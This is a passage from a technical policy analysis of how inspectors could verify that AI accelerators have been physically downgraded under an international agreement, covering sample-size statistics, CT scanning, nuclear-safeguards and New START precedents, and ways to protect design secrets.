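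The holes should be in the same places on every unit. The inspector could then compare every accelerator with the same picture and would not need Nvidia's record of faulty blocks, although some units would keep fewer working blocks than others. Suppose the agreement requires the owner to destroy the same 36 of the 72 pairs of blocks on every GH100 die. Each unit would have at most 72 of its 144 blocks working, and as few as 60 if the factory had already disabled six of the remaining pairs.

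A factory making new dies could leave out the unwanted blocks. An infrared photograph would then show an empty area where the blocks would have been. If the whole die were made smaller instead, even a simple X-ray image would show the difference. The absence of the blocks would be the strongest evidence, but this method requires a new chip design and can't be applied to accelerators that already exist.

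If the parties preferred fuses, the designer could make them tens of micrometres long, group them near the edge of the die and keep other wiring away from them. A few permanently intact fuses and a few permanently blown ones would give the inspector references for comparison. The fuses should interrupt the block's power or data directly, so that no register or firmware setting can override them.

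A built-in test could also read out the state of the die's fuses, but the inspector would have to rule out extra circuits that fake the result. Huang proposes combining such tests with infrared photographs. A designer can make the correct result depend on so much stored information that any circuit able to fake it would be large enough to see in the photographs. He estimates that a 28 nm chip would need only a few extra bits, while chips with smaller transistors would need more. This method could help with a new die whose design the inspectors had checked, but it can't be added to an H100.

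## How many accelerators must be inspected?

A CT scan occupies a scanner for minutes or hours, and cross-sectioning destroys the accelerator, so an inspector who has to check 100,000 accelerators will examine a random sample. The sample should be large enough that it will probably include at least one unit in violation if the owner has cheated on a scale that matters. The required sample size is calculated the same way whether the owner never downgraded the units or a workshop later restored them.

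### The chance of finding at least one

Suppose an owner has N accelerators, M of which are in violation, and the inspector picks n at random. There are C(N, n) possible samples, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N. Of these samples, C(N − M, n) contain only compliant units. The probability of missing every violation is the second number divided by the first, which makes the detection probability:

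P = 1 − C(N − M, n)/C(N, n)

Suppose two of 10 accelerators are in violation and three are inspected. Of the 120 possible samples, 56 contain neither violating accelerator, so the probability of detecting at least one violation is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

For a large stock there is a simpler approximation. Each pick has a probability of about 1 − M/N of landing on a compliant unit, and all n picks have to do so for the owner to escape:

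P ≈ 1 − (1 − M/N)ⁿ

Solving for n gives the sample size:

n ≈ ln(1 − P)/ln(1 − M/N)

This treats each pick as if the inspector had put the previous unit back, so it asks for too many inspections when the sample is a large part of the stock. A closer approximation looks at each violating unit instead of each pick. A given unit stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N, and all M of them have to stay out:

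n ≈ N × [1 − (1 − P)^(1/M)]

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, also uses an approximate formula for sample size. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the formula gives a sample size at most three items larger than the exact calculation does in every case relevant to nuclear inspections.

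For 100,000 accelerators and a detection probability of 95%, the results are:

| Units in violation | Share of the stock | Sample, simple formula | Sample, exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 299 | 298 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,995 | About 2,950 |
| 16 | 0.016% | About 18,700 | About 17,100 |

On average, each of the exact samples would contain about three units in violation, so inspecting roughly 3N/M units gives about a 95% chance of detection.

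The sample size depends mainly on the share of units in violation. If that share is 1%, the inspector must check 258 units in a stock of 1,000, 294 in a stock of 10,000 and 299 in a stock of a million. But if the parties want to detect a fixed number of violations, the sample grows with the stock. To find at least one of 16 restored units, the inspector must check about 17% of the accelerators, however many there are.

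### How many restored accelerators would matter?

The choice of M is a policy judgement, and nobody has agreed on a number for accelerators. Nuclear inspectors do have an agreed figure, which the IAEA calls a significant quantity. It is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out, for example 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

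One way to choose M is to consider how quickly the restored units could reach a limit on training. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. At full speed, 1,000 restored H100s would reach this limit in 12 days, 100 would take about four months, and 16 would take about two years. Real training runs are slower because the processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

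A value of 16 would match the same draft's limit on H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Applying it to a downgraded stock would be very cautious, and would require a sample nearly six times as large as a value of 100 would. The parties might reasonably decide that the risk from a two-year run on 16 accelerators is small enough to accept.

Any value they choose may need to fall over time because, as Scher and colleagues point out, better algorithms and data rapidly increase what a model can do for a given amount of training. If 50 accelerators could soon do the work of 100, the sample would have to grow from about 2,950 to 5,800.

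The number of inspections also depends on the chosen detection probability. For 100 violations among 100,000 units, a 50% chance of detection requires about 690 inspections, a 90% chance about 2,280 and a 99% chance about 4,500. Inspection schemes don't always aim for near-certainty. The IAEA's glossary gives checks with a 50% detection probability as an example for fresh nuclear fuel. A 50% chance of getting caught might deter an owner who expects severe penalties.

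### When the inspection can miss a violation

The formulas so far assume that the inspector recognises every violation in the sample. If the method has a sensitivity s, each pick finds a violation with probability sM/N instead of M/N:

n ≈ ln(1 − P)/ln(1 − sM/N)

With 1,000 violations among 100,000 units and an illustrative sensitivity of 0.8, the inspector needs to check about 370 units instead of 300. Dividing the result of the closer formula by s adjusts it for sensitivity, which gives about 3,700 units for 100 violations and 21,300 for 16.

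A somewhat larger sample can therefore make up for a moderate loss of sensitivity, but only if the misses are independent. They would be if the scan overlooked one restored unit in five because of noise or an awkward angle. However, an owner would probably restore every unit in the same way, and a scanner that can't detect that kind of repair would miss it on all of them. If "80% sensitivity" means an 80% chance that the scanner can detect the owner's chosen repair at all, the detection probability can never exceed 80%, even if the inspector scans the entire stock. The inspector would then need a different inspection method, or the parties would need to agree on a downgrade that is harder to reverse undetected.

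### False alarms in a large sample

Larger samples also produce more false alarms. Suppose a scan wrongly flags 1% of compliant units. In a sample of 373 from a fully compliant stock, it would flag three or four on average, and the probability of at least one flag would be:

1 − 0.99³⁷³ ≈ 98%

An honest owner would almost always fail if one flagged unit counted as proof of a violation. To keep the chance of a false accusation below 5%, the scan would have to wrongly flag fewer than one compliant unit in 7,000.

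Retesting the flagged units is an easier way to achieve this. A second test with the same 1% false-alarm rate, and errors unrelated to those of the first, would reduce the chance of a false accusation across the whole sample to about 4%. But if the second test has a sensitivity of 0.9, the combined sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.72, and the sample has to grow to about 415 units.

Nuclear inspectors similarly compare the measured value of each selected item with the value the operator reported, and investigate any difference above a set threshold, according to *The effectiveness of sampling plans*. The paper also studies a test that combines the differences across a group of items, which is better at detecting small falsifications spread over many of them. An inspector of accelerators could do something similar with solder joints. One joint that is slightly too thick proves little, but joints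 at the agreed break that are slightly too thick on average across 300 units would need an explanation.

### Shavit's and Baker's estimates

Two researchers have already applied this kind of sampling to AI chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit proposes a way to detect large training runs that break an agreed rule. Each chip would occasionally log a snapshot of the model it was training, and inspectors would check the logs of a random sample of chips. A large run uses many chips, and inspectors need to find an incriminating snapshot from only one of them.

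For a run that lasts a year, Shavit's formula for the number of inspections per year reduces to:

n ≈ ln(1 − P)/ln(1 − wM/N)

M is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in that time. The factor w is the probability that a chip in the run has logged at least one snapshot, so it enters the calculation in the same way as sensitivity. If a chip logs one snapshot every ten days on average, and inspectors take a sample every 30 days, w is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%.

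Shavit gives these results for an owner with 100,000 H100s and a detection probability of 90%:

| Training run | H100s needed to finish in a year | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020 | 10 | 24,300 |
| PaLM, Google's language model of 2022 | 82 | 2,980 |
| Projected model with 280 billion parameters | 314 | 771 |
| Projected model with a trillion parameters | 4,030 | 60 |

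The owner might try to hide a run by using a tenth of the chips for ten times as long. Shavit shows that this hardly helps, because each chip then goes through ten times as many rounds of sampling. In the cases Shavit calculated, stretching a run by up to 100 times reduced the detection probability by less than 5%. Restored accelerators likewise risk discovery for as long as they stay restored.

Shavit also estimates how many inspectors a worldwide scheme would need. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, detecting a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. This workload, about four chips per working day, is plausible for reading logs and checking for tampering, but would be demanding for CT scans and impossible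 for teardowns.

Baker uses a slightly simpler formula, which leaves out the snapshots and adds F, the number of times a year that inspectors repeat the sampling:

inspections per year = F × ln(1 − P)/ln(1 − M/N)

Baker assumes a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, far more than existed at the time, and one round of sampling a year. To have a 90% chance of detecting a serious violation, inspectors would have to examine about 58,000 chips a year if the violation required 100,000 chips, and about 580,000 if it required 10,000. For comparison, Baker estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year when it checks the inventories of nuclear facilities.

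Baker calls these figures extremely rough. With a sensitivity of 0.8 instead of 1, the range would rise to about 72,000 to 720,000. The numbers stay manageable mainly because the violations Baker considers are large. If a violation involved only 100 restored accelerators in a stock of 2.5 billion, inspectors would need to examine about 57 million a year.

### Quick and slow checks in nuclear safeguards

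Nuclear inspectors rarely rely on one instrument. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) shows how to combine three. In its example, a pond holds 2,500 spent fuel assemblies, each a bundle of 96 fuel rods with about 2 kg of plutonium in total. The inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting the theft of 8 kg of plutonium.

| Instrument | Time per assembly | Smallest theft it can detect | Assemblies to check |
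|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer that shows the fuel's blue glow | 3 seconds | Every rod | 172 |
| Digital camera that measures the glow | 1 minute | 30% of the rods | 543 |
| Gamma-ray tomography | 7 minutes | One rod | 379 |

The mix is necessary because a thief can take the plutonium in different ways. Any of the instruments can easily detect four emptied assemblies, but with only four targets in the pond, the inspectors need a total sample of 1,094. The thief could instead take 28 rods from each of 14 assemblies, which is just below what the camera can detect, so only tomography would reveal the theft. But with 14 targets instead of four, 379 of these slow checks are enough. Even this efficient plan would take an experienced inspector about 53 hours of measurement, which Krieger and colleagues consider unrealistic.

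Quick checks can be almost worthless if inspectors do too few slow ones. In another example, inspectors check all 2,000 assemblies in the pond, 1,980 with the quick viewer and 20 with tomography. The detection probability is only about 3%, because a thief can fool the viewer by leaving a single rod in each assembly he steals from, and tomography covers just 1% of the assemblies.

An owner of downgraded accelerators has a similar choice. To regain the links of 100 intact A100s, the owner could reconnect all 12 links on 100 units or a single link on 1,200. Reconnecting everything leaves more evidence on fewer units, which suits a quick scan of a large sample. Reconnecting one link leaves less evidence on more units, and a sharper scan of a smaller sample would be better at finding it. (Single links on many accelerators would also be less useful for training.)

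The comparison fails when a small physical change restores a large capability. A fuel assembly with more missing rods always looks emptier, but an owner might restore half of an accelerator's arithmetic units by repairing one tiny wire. A quick scan would then miss a complete restoration as easily as a partial one.

Most of these plans also assume that a cheater falsifies every chosen item by the same amount. Krieger and colleagues tried a case where the cheater took four rods from some assemblies and 30 from others. A plan designed for 50% detection caught this mixture at least 85% of the time, but they leave open whether equal falsification is always the worst case. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* also tested the assumption and found that the effectiveness of mid-range measurements, which detect partial removals, was significantly more complex than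 the standard model suggests.

### X-ray many, dismantle few

Inspectors could first scan most of the sample with CT, then dismantle only the units that remain suspicious, plus a small random selection. The example below uses 100,000 accelerators and a target of a 95% chance of detecting 100 restored ones.

The estimate assumes that a short CT scan of the agreed location detects 80% of restored units and wrongly flags 1% of compliant ones. Each flagged unit then gets a longer, sharper scan, which confirms 95% of the real violations and clears 90% of the false alarms. Together, the two scans detect 76% of restored units (0.8 × 0.95), so inspectors need a sample of about 3,900 units. These performance figures are guesses and would have to be replaced with results from a blind trial.

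The cost of destroyed units depends on the price of an accelerator. Scher and colleagues estimated the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. The other figures are also assumptions: $200 per hour of scanning, two hours for a short scan including handling, eight hours for a long scan, and $10,000 to cut cross-sections through a dismantled unit.

| Step | Units if the owner has complied | Approximate cost |
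|---|---|---|
| Short CT scan of a random sample | 3,900 | $1.6 million |
| Long CT scan of flagged units | 39 | $60,000 |
| Dismantling of units that remain suspicious | 4 | $160,000 |
| Dismantling of randomly chosen units that passed | 30 | $1.2 million |

The total is about $3 million, or 0.1% of what the stock would cost new at the 2025 price. Two scanners running around the clock could finish the short scans in five and a half months. Dismantling the whole sample instead would cost about $122 million even if it never missed a violation, because inspectors would destroy about 2,950 accelerators worth $92 million and pay $30 million for laboratory work. For 16 violations, they would destroy about 17,100 accelerators worth more than $530 million.

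Inspections would also reduce the owner's computing time. Baker assumes that examining one chip takes 100 chips out of use for a day, since inspectors may have to shut down the equipment around it. At that rate, inspecting a sample of 3,900 chips would mean the owner loses about 1% of the stock's capacity for the year.

The 30 random teardowns are meant to catch repairs that X-rays can't show, but they are likely to find one only if such repairs are widespread. If the owner has repaired about 9,500 of the 100,000 units, the teardowns have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The chance falls to 26% for 1,000 repaired units and 3% for 100. The two-stage plan needs few teardowns because it relies on CT to reveal the violation, so it suits modifications such as a missing memory stack or a wide trench through the wiring, but not a blown fuse.

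If confirming the downgrade required delayering the whole processor die, the 30 random teardowns alone would cost more than $20 million at the earlier estimate of $750,000 each. Tearing down 2,950 would cost over $2 billion.

### Several sites and several models

Owners usually keep accelerators at more than one site. Taking the whole sample at one randomly chosen site would be convenient, but the chance of detection would then depend on how the owner has distributed the restored units. Suppose the 100,000 units are spread equally over ten data centres, and the inspectors examine 2,950 units at one of them with a method that never misses. If the owner has spread 100 restored units evenly across the data centres, the inspectors have a 97% chance of finding at least one, but if all 100 are in one data centre, they have only a 10% chance of choosing it.

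Taking 295 units from each site gives a detection probability of about 95% wherever the restored units are. But the inspectors then have to travel more, or the owner has to ship the selected units to one laboratory.

Inspectors should select units at all sites at the same time. According to the IAEA, a state might hide a theft by borrowing material from another facility during an inspection. An owner with advance notice could similarly move compliant accelerators to the site about to be inspected. Several owners could also cooperate, each contributing a few restored units. Shavit proposes treating all the owners as one and sampling from their combined stock, though this requires more inspections in total.

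If a stock contains different models, inspectors should sort it by model and sample a larger share of the more powerful ones, because the owner needs to restore fewer of those to reach the same computing power. If some accelerators are twice as powerful as an H100, for example, the owner could reach 16 H100-equivalents by restoring eight of them. In a stock of 100,000 such units, the required sample would rise from 17,100 to about 31,200. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines a similar problem with nuclear material. The standard plans assume that every item in a group contains the same amount, but when the amounts vary, a thief can take the fullest items and needs fewer of them.

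When items are sorted into groups, a thief can reduce the chance of detection by stealing from more than one group. Krieger and colleagues set sample sizes for two groups of fuel assemblies so that each group would have a 90% detection probability if the whole theft took place there. When the thief took 2 kg from one group and 6 kg from the other, the overall probability fell to 88%. The inspectors had to check a few more assemblies in each group to make up for this small difference.

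### Repeat inspections

A restored accelerator missed in one inspection may be found in the next. If each yearly sample has a 38% chance of finding at least one of 16 restored units, three independent samples have a 76% chance. Inspectors who expect to return can therefore accept a lower detection probability per inspection, provided that the parties can tolerate finding a violation a few years late.

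Spreading a year's inspections over several visits is usually better than doing them all at once. Twelve monthly samples of 250 units each would have about a 95% chance of detecting 100 restored accelerators that stayed in the stock all year. Each sample alone would have a 22% chance, so inspectors might discover the violation early. The owner would also have no long period without inspections. Baker recommends short notice and random timing for the same reason.

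Units that have passed must stay eligible for the next sample. Otherwise the owner could safely undo the downgrade on each one as soon as the inspectors had finished with it. Seals can reduce the work. The IAEA uses seals and cameras to confirm that nothing has changed, which avoids measuring the same items again. Similarly, if accelerators scanned last year still have intact seals, inspectors might need to rescan only a few of them. Seals are worth using this way only if they are harder to defeat than the downgrade is to reverse.

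Repeated sampling doesn't help if the inspection method can't detect the repair. If a CT scan always misses a particular kind of reconnection, ten years of clean scans would provide no more evidence that the reconnection is absent than a single clean scan would.

### Why a clean sample gives no certainty

Plant-health inspectors face the same limit when they check shipments for pests. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) states that sampling can never prove a pest is absent. It can only show, with known confidence, that any infestation is below a specified level.

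Finding no violations in a sample of 2,950 accelerators from a stock of 100,000 is good evidence against there being 100 or more, because a perfect inspection method would then find at least one at least 95% of the time. It is much weaker evidence against there being 16, because the sample would miss all of them 62% of the time. If only one accelerator had been restored, the sample would miss it 97% of the time.

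The 95% figure is also not the probability that the owner has complied. That depends on how likely cheating seemed before the inspection. Suppose another state thought there was an even chance that the owner had restored 100 units, with full compliance as the only alternative. After a clean sample, the probability of cheating would be:

(0.5 × 0.05)/(0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 5%

If the state had instead suspected 16 restored units, the same clean sample would reduce the probability only from 50% to 38%.

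## What would make the findings trustworthy to both sides?

The sample-size formulas hold only if the inspector draws units from a complete list, receives the ones drawn, and compares them with a reliable reference. If any of these conditions fails, a clean result means little, however sharp the scans are. The owner also needs protection from an inspector who could damage a unit and blame the owner, misread a scan, or take home images of a valuable design.

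### Rules for drawing the sample

| Condition | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Complete inventory | The result doesn't cover accelerators missing from the list |
| Selection by the inspector, from unique identifiers | The owner presents only units that will pass |
| Short notice | The owner moves or alters units before the inspector arrives |
| Chain of custody | The laboratory examines the wrong unit, or one that someone altered on the way |
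| Trusted reference unit | The inspector compares the sample with a faulty standard |
| Equipment both sides accept | Either side can dismiss the result as rigged |

New START, a 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, included a detailed inventory. According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), the two countries exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when weapons moved, and gave every missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier. By February 2023 they had exchanged 25,449 notifications and carried out 328 inspections. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) explains that most notifications help each side verify compliance, especially when combined with inspections. An accelerator inventory could similarly record each unit's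 model, location and downgrade date, and the owner would update it whenever a unit moved, broke down or was scrapped.

An owner could still leave units off the list. Baker recounts that an early system of nuclear inspections focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, although the weapons programmes were all discovered or ended before they produced a weapon. Accelerator inspectors would have the advantage that few companies make the parts, so they could compare the owner's list with the makers' sales records.

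Once the owner has committed to a list, the inspector chooses from it. *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023), written by American, Russian and German specialists for the Deep Cuts Commission, describes this step at a missile base. Inspectors received a list of every deployed missile there, with its location and number of warheads, and picked one to check. Both governments thought that checking even one missile per visit created enough risk of discovery to deter cheating.

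An owner might suspect the inspector of singling out accelerators that do sensitive work. To keep either side from controlling the choice, each could write down a secret number and reveal it at the same moment. If the stock is 100,000 units and the numbers are 61,234 and 88,901, the sum is 150,135. Subtracting 100,000 gives 50,135, so the inspector examines unit 50,135 on the list.

The inspector then has to confirm that the unit is the one on the list. A printed label is weak evidence, and an identifier stored in the die's fuses is better. Matching the unit against a CT scan taken on the day of the downgrade might be better still, because small voids form at random in solder and their pattern would be hard to reproduce. Years of heating might change some of the voids, so engineers would have to test how long the pattern stays recognisable.

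The right notice period depends on how long it takes to restore or re-cut a downgraded unit. A few days' notice does little harm if that takes weeks, but if it takes an hour, no practical notice is short enough and the inspector has to rely on seals or cameras. In either case, the owner should stop moving accelerators as soon as the inspector names the site. The agreement also needs a rule for refusals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the parties could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself and presume that it hides a more serious one.

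After a unit is selected, both sides should seal its crate, travel with it and sign for each handover until the analysis begins. These records also protect the owner, who could not otherwise disprove a claim that the laboratory had found a restored link. Because a teardown cannot be repeated on the same unit, the laboratory should work in front of both sides and set aside some material, such as one memory stack, for a second laboratory.

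Both sides could pick the reference unit at random, watch a technician downgrade it, and store it under two seals so that neither side could open it alone. The scanner's maker could supply several identical machines, and the inspector would choose one at random to use and others to take apart. Each side could also bring a few accelerators whose condition only it knew, to test whether the scanner sorted them correctly.

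Trust in the findings also depends on who inspects. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties for *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution 47% of the time. The researchers argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. They worry about recruitment, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior AI engineers can earn $500,000 or more. The gap is probably smaller for the failure analysts who would run X-ray scanners.

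### How quickly a clean result goes out of date

Inspections should come often enough that the owner can't complete a violation between two of them. The time available to inspectors is roughly:

time to restore the units + time to do the forbidden work + time to downgrade them again

1,000 restored H100s would need about 12 days at full speed to reach the draft treaty's limit on training. If restoring the units took a day and downgrading them again took another, the whole violation would last two weeks, and monthly inspections could miss it. If the owner had to rebuild packages at ten a day, restoring them all would take more than three months, and several monthly samples could include some of the restored units.

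The IAEA plans its nuclear inspections by similar reasoning. It aims to detect the loss of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which would take much more work to use in a weapon.

Other measures can cover the time between inspections, or reduce the need for them:

| Measure | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seal | Whether someone has opened the unit or server | Ordinary repairs break it |
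| Camera | Who handled the accelerators, and when | It can't see inside a package, and an outage leaves a gap |
| Repeat inspection | The condition of the sampled units that day | It can miss a change that someone makes and undoes between visits |
| Watching the downgrade | That a technician changed every unit | It provides no evidence about what happens afterwards |

Seals are hard to maintain in a working data centre because repairs break them. If 5% of 100,000 accelerators needed repair each year, technicians would have to break about 14 seals a day. An inspector would have to be present, or the owner would have to set the faulty units aside until the next visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to develop.

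If inspectors watch the downgrade, they get evidence about every unit instead of a sample. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe a precedent from the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A downgrade workshop could have a single guarded entrance. If 1,000 accelerators went in, inspectors would expect to count 1,000 downgraded ones coming out and to see technicians destroy every part they had removed. Inspectors could also scan each unit on its way out, to give later inspectors the record they need to tell the agreed damage from a repair.

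The work would be slow but manageable. If each downgrade took two hours, ten workbenches running around the clock would finish 120 units a day and need over two years for 100,000. Fifty workbenches would need about five and a half months.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring as the main check on AI, with on-site inspections as a backstop. For downgraded accelerators, the balance between the two should depend on how hard the change is to reverse. If a technician could undo the change in an hour, the owner would have to accept nearly as many seals and cameras as for an unmodified accelerator, which would leave little reason to downgrade it.

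### The dispute over converted launchers and bombers

The United States and Russia disagreed for years about whether modified hardware could still be used for its original purpose. New START limited each country to 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, including those in reserve. A country could remove one from the count by destroying it or converting it so it could no longer use nuclear weapons. *The New START Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) describes the rules for destruction and conversion as far less demanding than those in the 1991 treaty that New START replaced.

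The United States converted 56 Trident launch tubes, four on each of its 14 missile submarines. The navy reportedly removed the gas generators that push a missile out of the tube and bolted the covers shut, but the tubes were still big enough for a missile. The United States also converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only non-nuclear weapons, such as the conventional cruise missile mentioned in the Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*. The air force reportedly removed the equipment that connects a nuclear weapon to the aircraft.

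Russia's foreign ministry said it could not verify that these launchers and bombers were no longer able to carry nuclear weapons, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (2018). It also objected that the United States had not counted four training silos. The United States had declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, which was the limit, so by Russia's count it was over by 101 (56 launchers, 41 bombers and 4 silos).

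The United States rejected the complaint. The State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) maintains that the conversions left the tubes and bombers unable to use nuclear weapons. It adds that the United States demonstrated the procedures and exhibited the results, as the treaty required, and that Russia had the right to inspect them. The two governments later agreed on extra voluntary measures for the submarine tubes, but in December 2023 the Deep Cuts Commission still listed the bombers as a matter for discussion.

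By then New START had largely stopped working. The pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, and they never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and accused the United States of a "material breach". *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) lists the conversions among Russia's grievances but quotes analysts who thought the real reason for the suspension was the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration*, 2026).

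### How far the parallel holds

Russia could look at a converted tube and still argue that the conversion could be reversed, so clearer images would not have settled this dispute. Access was not the main obstacle, since the Deep Cuts Commission notes that both countries regularly used all 18 of their yearly inspections through 2019. The treaty required the United States to demonstrate an ambiguous procedure, but it did not require the demonstration to convince Russia.

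An agreement that only required accelerators to be "incapable" of large-scale training would invite disputes. The parties would do better to agree on the exact change, the evidence that will prove it and who decides whether the evidence is good enough. They could also test the change before approving it. The owner would give the other side's engineers 20 downgraded units and a few months to try to restore them. If the engineers succeeded, the parties could choose a different change before the owner downgraded the rest of its stock.

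If a modification is reversible, the owner could also leave the agreement and openly restore its accelerators. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the treaty's limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers was meant to prevent a similar "break out", in which a country leaves the treaty and quickly puts its reserve launchers to use. Inspection can't stop an owner from doing this, but a downgrade that takes months to undo would at least give the other parties time to respond.

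The comparison has limits. The dispute involved 97 converted launchers and bombers, all of them large. The Deep Cuts Commission expects each country to be able to count the other's silos, launch tubes and bombers by satellite with high confidence, but satellites can't count accelerators. But one restored launch tube could hold a missile with several nuclear warheads, while one restored accelerator makes almost no difference to a large training run. The parties to an accelerator agreement can therefore accept doubts about a few units, as long as they have a good estimate of how many might be in violation.

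### What the images could give away

A CT scan shows how a maker packages its dies, and delayering shows how it designs its circuits. This information often belongs to the accelerator's maker, not its owner. For an accelerator on general sale, secrecy is already limited, because a rival can buy one and take it apart, as TechInsights does. A company that designs accelerators only for its own data centres has more secrets to protect.

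Fuses need particular care, because an image sharp enough to confirm that one has blown could let an inspector read a secret key from the fuses beside it. The owner should also erase any stored data before handing over a unit, including the contents of the board's flash chip, which keeps its data without power.

Baker found that negotiators of nuclear agreements also faced pressure to protect state and commercial secrets. They still agreed to a good deal of openness, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker expects AI inspections to be acceptable on similar terms if researchers develop methods that protect sensitive information.

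One method from nuclear arms control is an information barrier, a sealed measuring system that analyses sensitive data internally and displays only an agreed answer, usually a green or red light. Engineers developed it because the radiation from a warhead can reveal its design. The system may check for a simple attribute, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or compare the measurements with a template recorded from a trusted warhead of the same type.

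An attribute check would be suitable for confirming that a memory stack is missing. The sealed computer could reconstruct a CT slice halfway up the block in the stack's place and show a green light if the slice contained no metal. The inspector would learn that the block was a blank and almost nothing else. For a severed link, the computer could compare the agreed location with a template from the reference unit.

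However, both sides would have to trust the computer. The inspector might fear that it always shows green, and the owner might fear that it keeps a copy of the images. Template comparison would also produce false alarms, since two compliant accelerators can contain memory from different suppliers or have different disabled blocks. An honest owner who got a red light could not explain it without showing the inspector the image.

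In principle, the computer could compare the scan with the maker's design file instead of a reference unit. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists checking a scanned layout against its design as an open research problem.

### Comparing two objects without recording an image

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, 2014) proposes a method that doesn't need a trusted computer. A zero-knowledge proof, an idea from cryptography, convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a warhead matches a trusted one.

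The inspector sends neutrons through the warhead towards a set of detectors, which record them as bubbles in a gel and contain no electronics. Fewer neutrons get through the denser parts, so the counts would normally form an image of the warhead. To prevent this, the owner secretly loads each detector with some bubbles beforehand. If m is the count expected from the trusted warhead at one detector, and N is a total that both sides have agreed on, the owner loads N − m bubbles. After the test, the detector holds:

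(N − m) + m′ = N + (m′ − m)

Here m′ is the count from the warhead under test. If the two warheads match, every detector holds about N bubbles, so the counts form no image. For example, with N = 10,000, a detector behind a dense part might start with 7,000 bubbles and gain 3,000, while one behind a thin part might start with 2,000 and gain 8,000.

Random variation could still reveal the warhead's design. Neutron counts vary by about the square root of their average, so a detector's count would vary more if it gained 8,000 neutrons than if it gained 3,000. The owner therefore has to let the starting numbers vary randomly in the same way. Every total then varies by about √10,000, or 100, whatever is inside the warhead.

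A dishonest owner might load the detectors to match a fake, so the owner prepares two sets and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the trusted warhead and which on the one being tested. If one set matches only the fake, the inspector has a 50% chance of using it on the trusted warhead and seeing a mismatch. After ten rounds, the owner's chance of escaping detection is 1 in 1,024.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea in computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues later built a version that could tell apart different arrangements of metal cubes (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016).

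An X-ray version for accelerators might use film that the owner had already exposed to a negative of the reference image. The main difficulty would be aligning the unit precisely. If a round microbump 30 µm across were out of place by 3 µm, a crescent with about 13% of the bump's area would appear on each side of it. Thousands of these crescents would look like violations and reveal the layout the method was supposed to hide. Packages warp slightly and solder joints differ, so even perfect alignment would not remove every mismatch. A CT scan would be harder still, because it would need a separate negative for each of its hundreds of views.

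The method is more promising for changes at least a millimetre across, because small shifts matter less at that scale. But an image that coarse reveals little about the design, so an ordinary X-ray image or a simple information barrier would probably be enough.

### How sharp should the images be?

An owner can reasonably ask for the lowest resolution that will confirm the agreed change. To see a trench 50 µm wide, the inspector needs a resolution of about 17 to 25 µm. Images at this resolution would show the memory stacks and the larger solder joints but not the interposer wiring. Once another government has a sharper image, neither the owner nor the accelerator's maker can take it back, and the maker may not have agreed to the inspection. Sharper scans also take longer and expose the memory to more radiation.

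The inspector has good reasons to object to a fixed limit on image resolution. The owner would know how small a repair has to be to go unnoticed. And if researchers later discovered a new way to restore the accelerators, inspectors couldn't look for it in the old, coarse images.

The parties could partly meet both concerns by using coarse scans for most of the sample and taking sharp images of a few random units. They would encrypt the sharp images and split the key so that neither side could open them alone. The agreement would have to state in advance when the owner must provide its half, for example after a unit fails a coarse scan. Otherwise, the owner could block every investigation. The risk to the maker would shrink with time, because a chip's design loses commercial value as newer designs replace it.

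This compromise would not work for a downgrade that depends on fuses. The inspector would need sharp images of every sampled unit, and those images might reveal the keys stored nearby. Parties who care about secrecy therefore have another reason to prefer a large hole or a missing memory stack.
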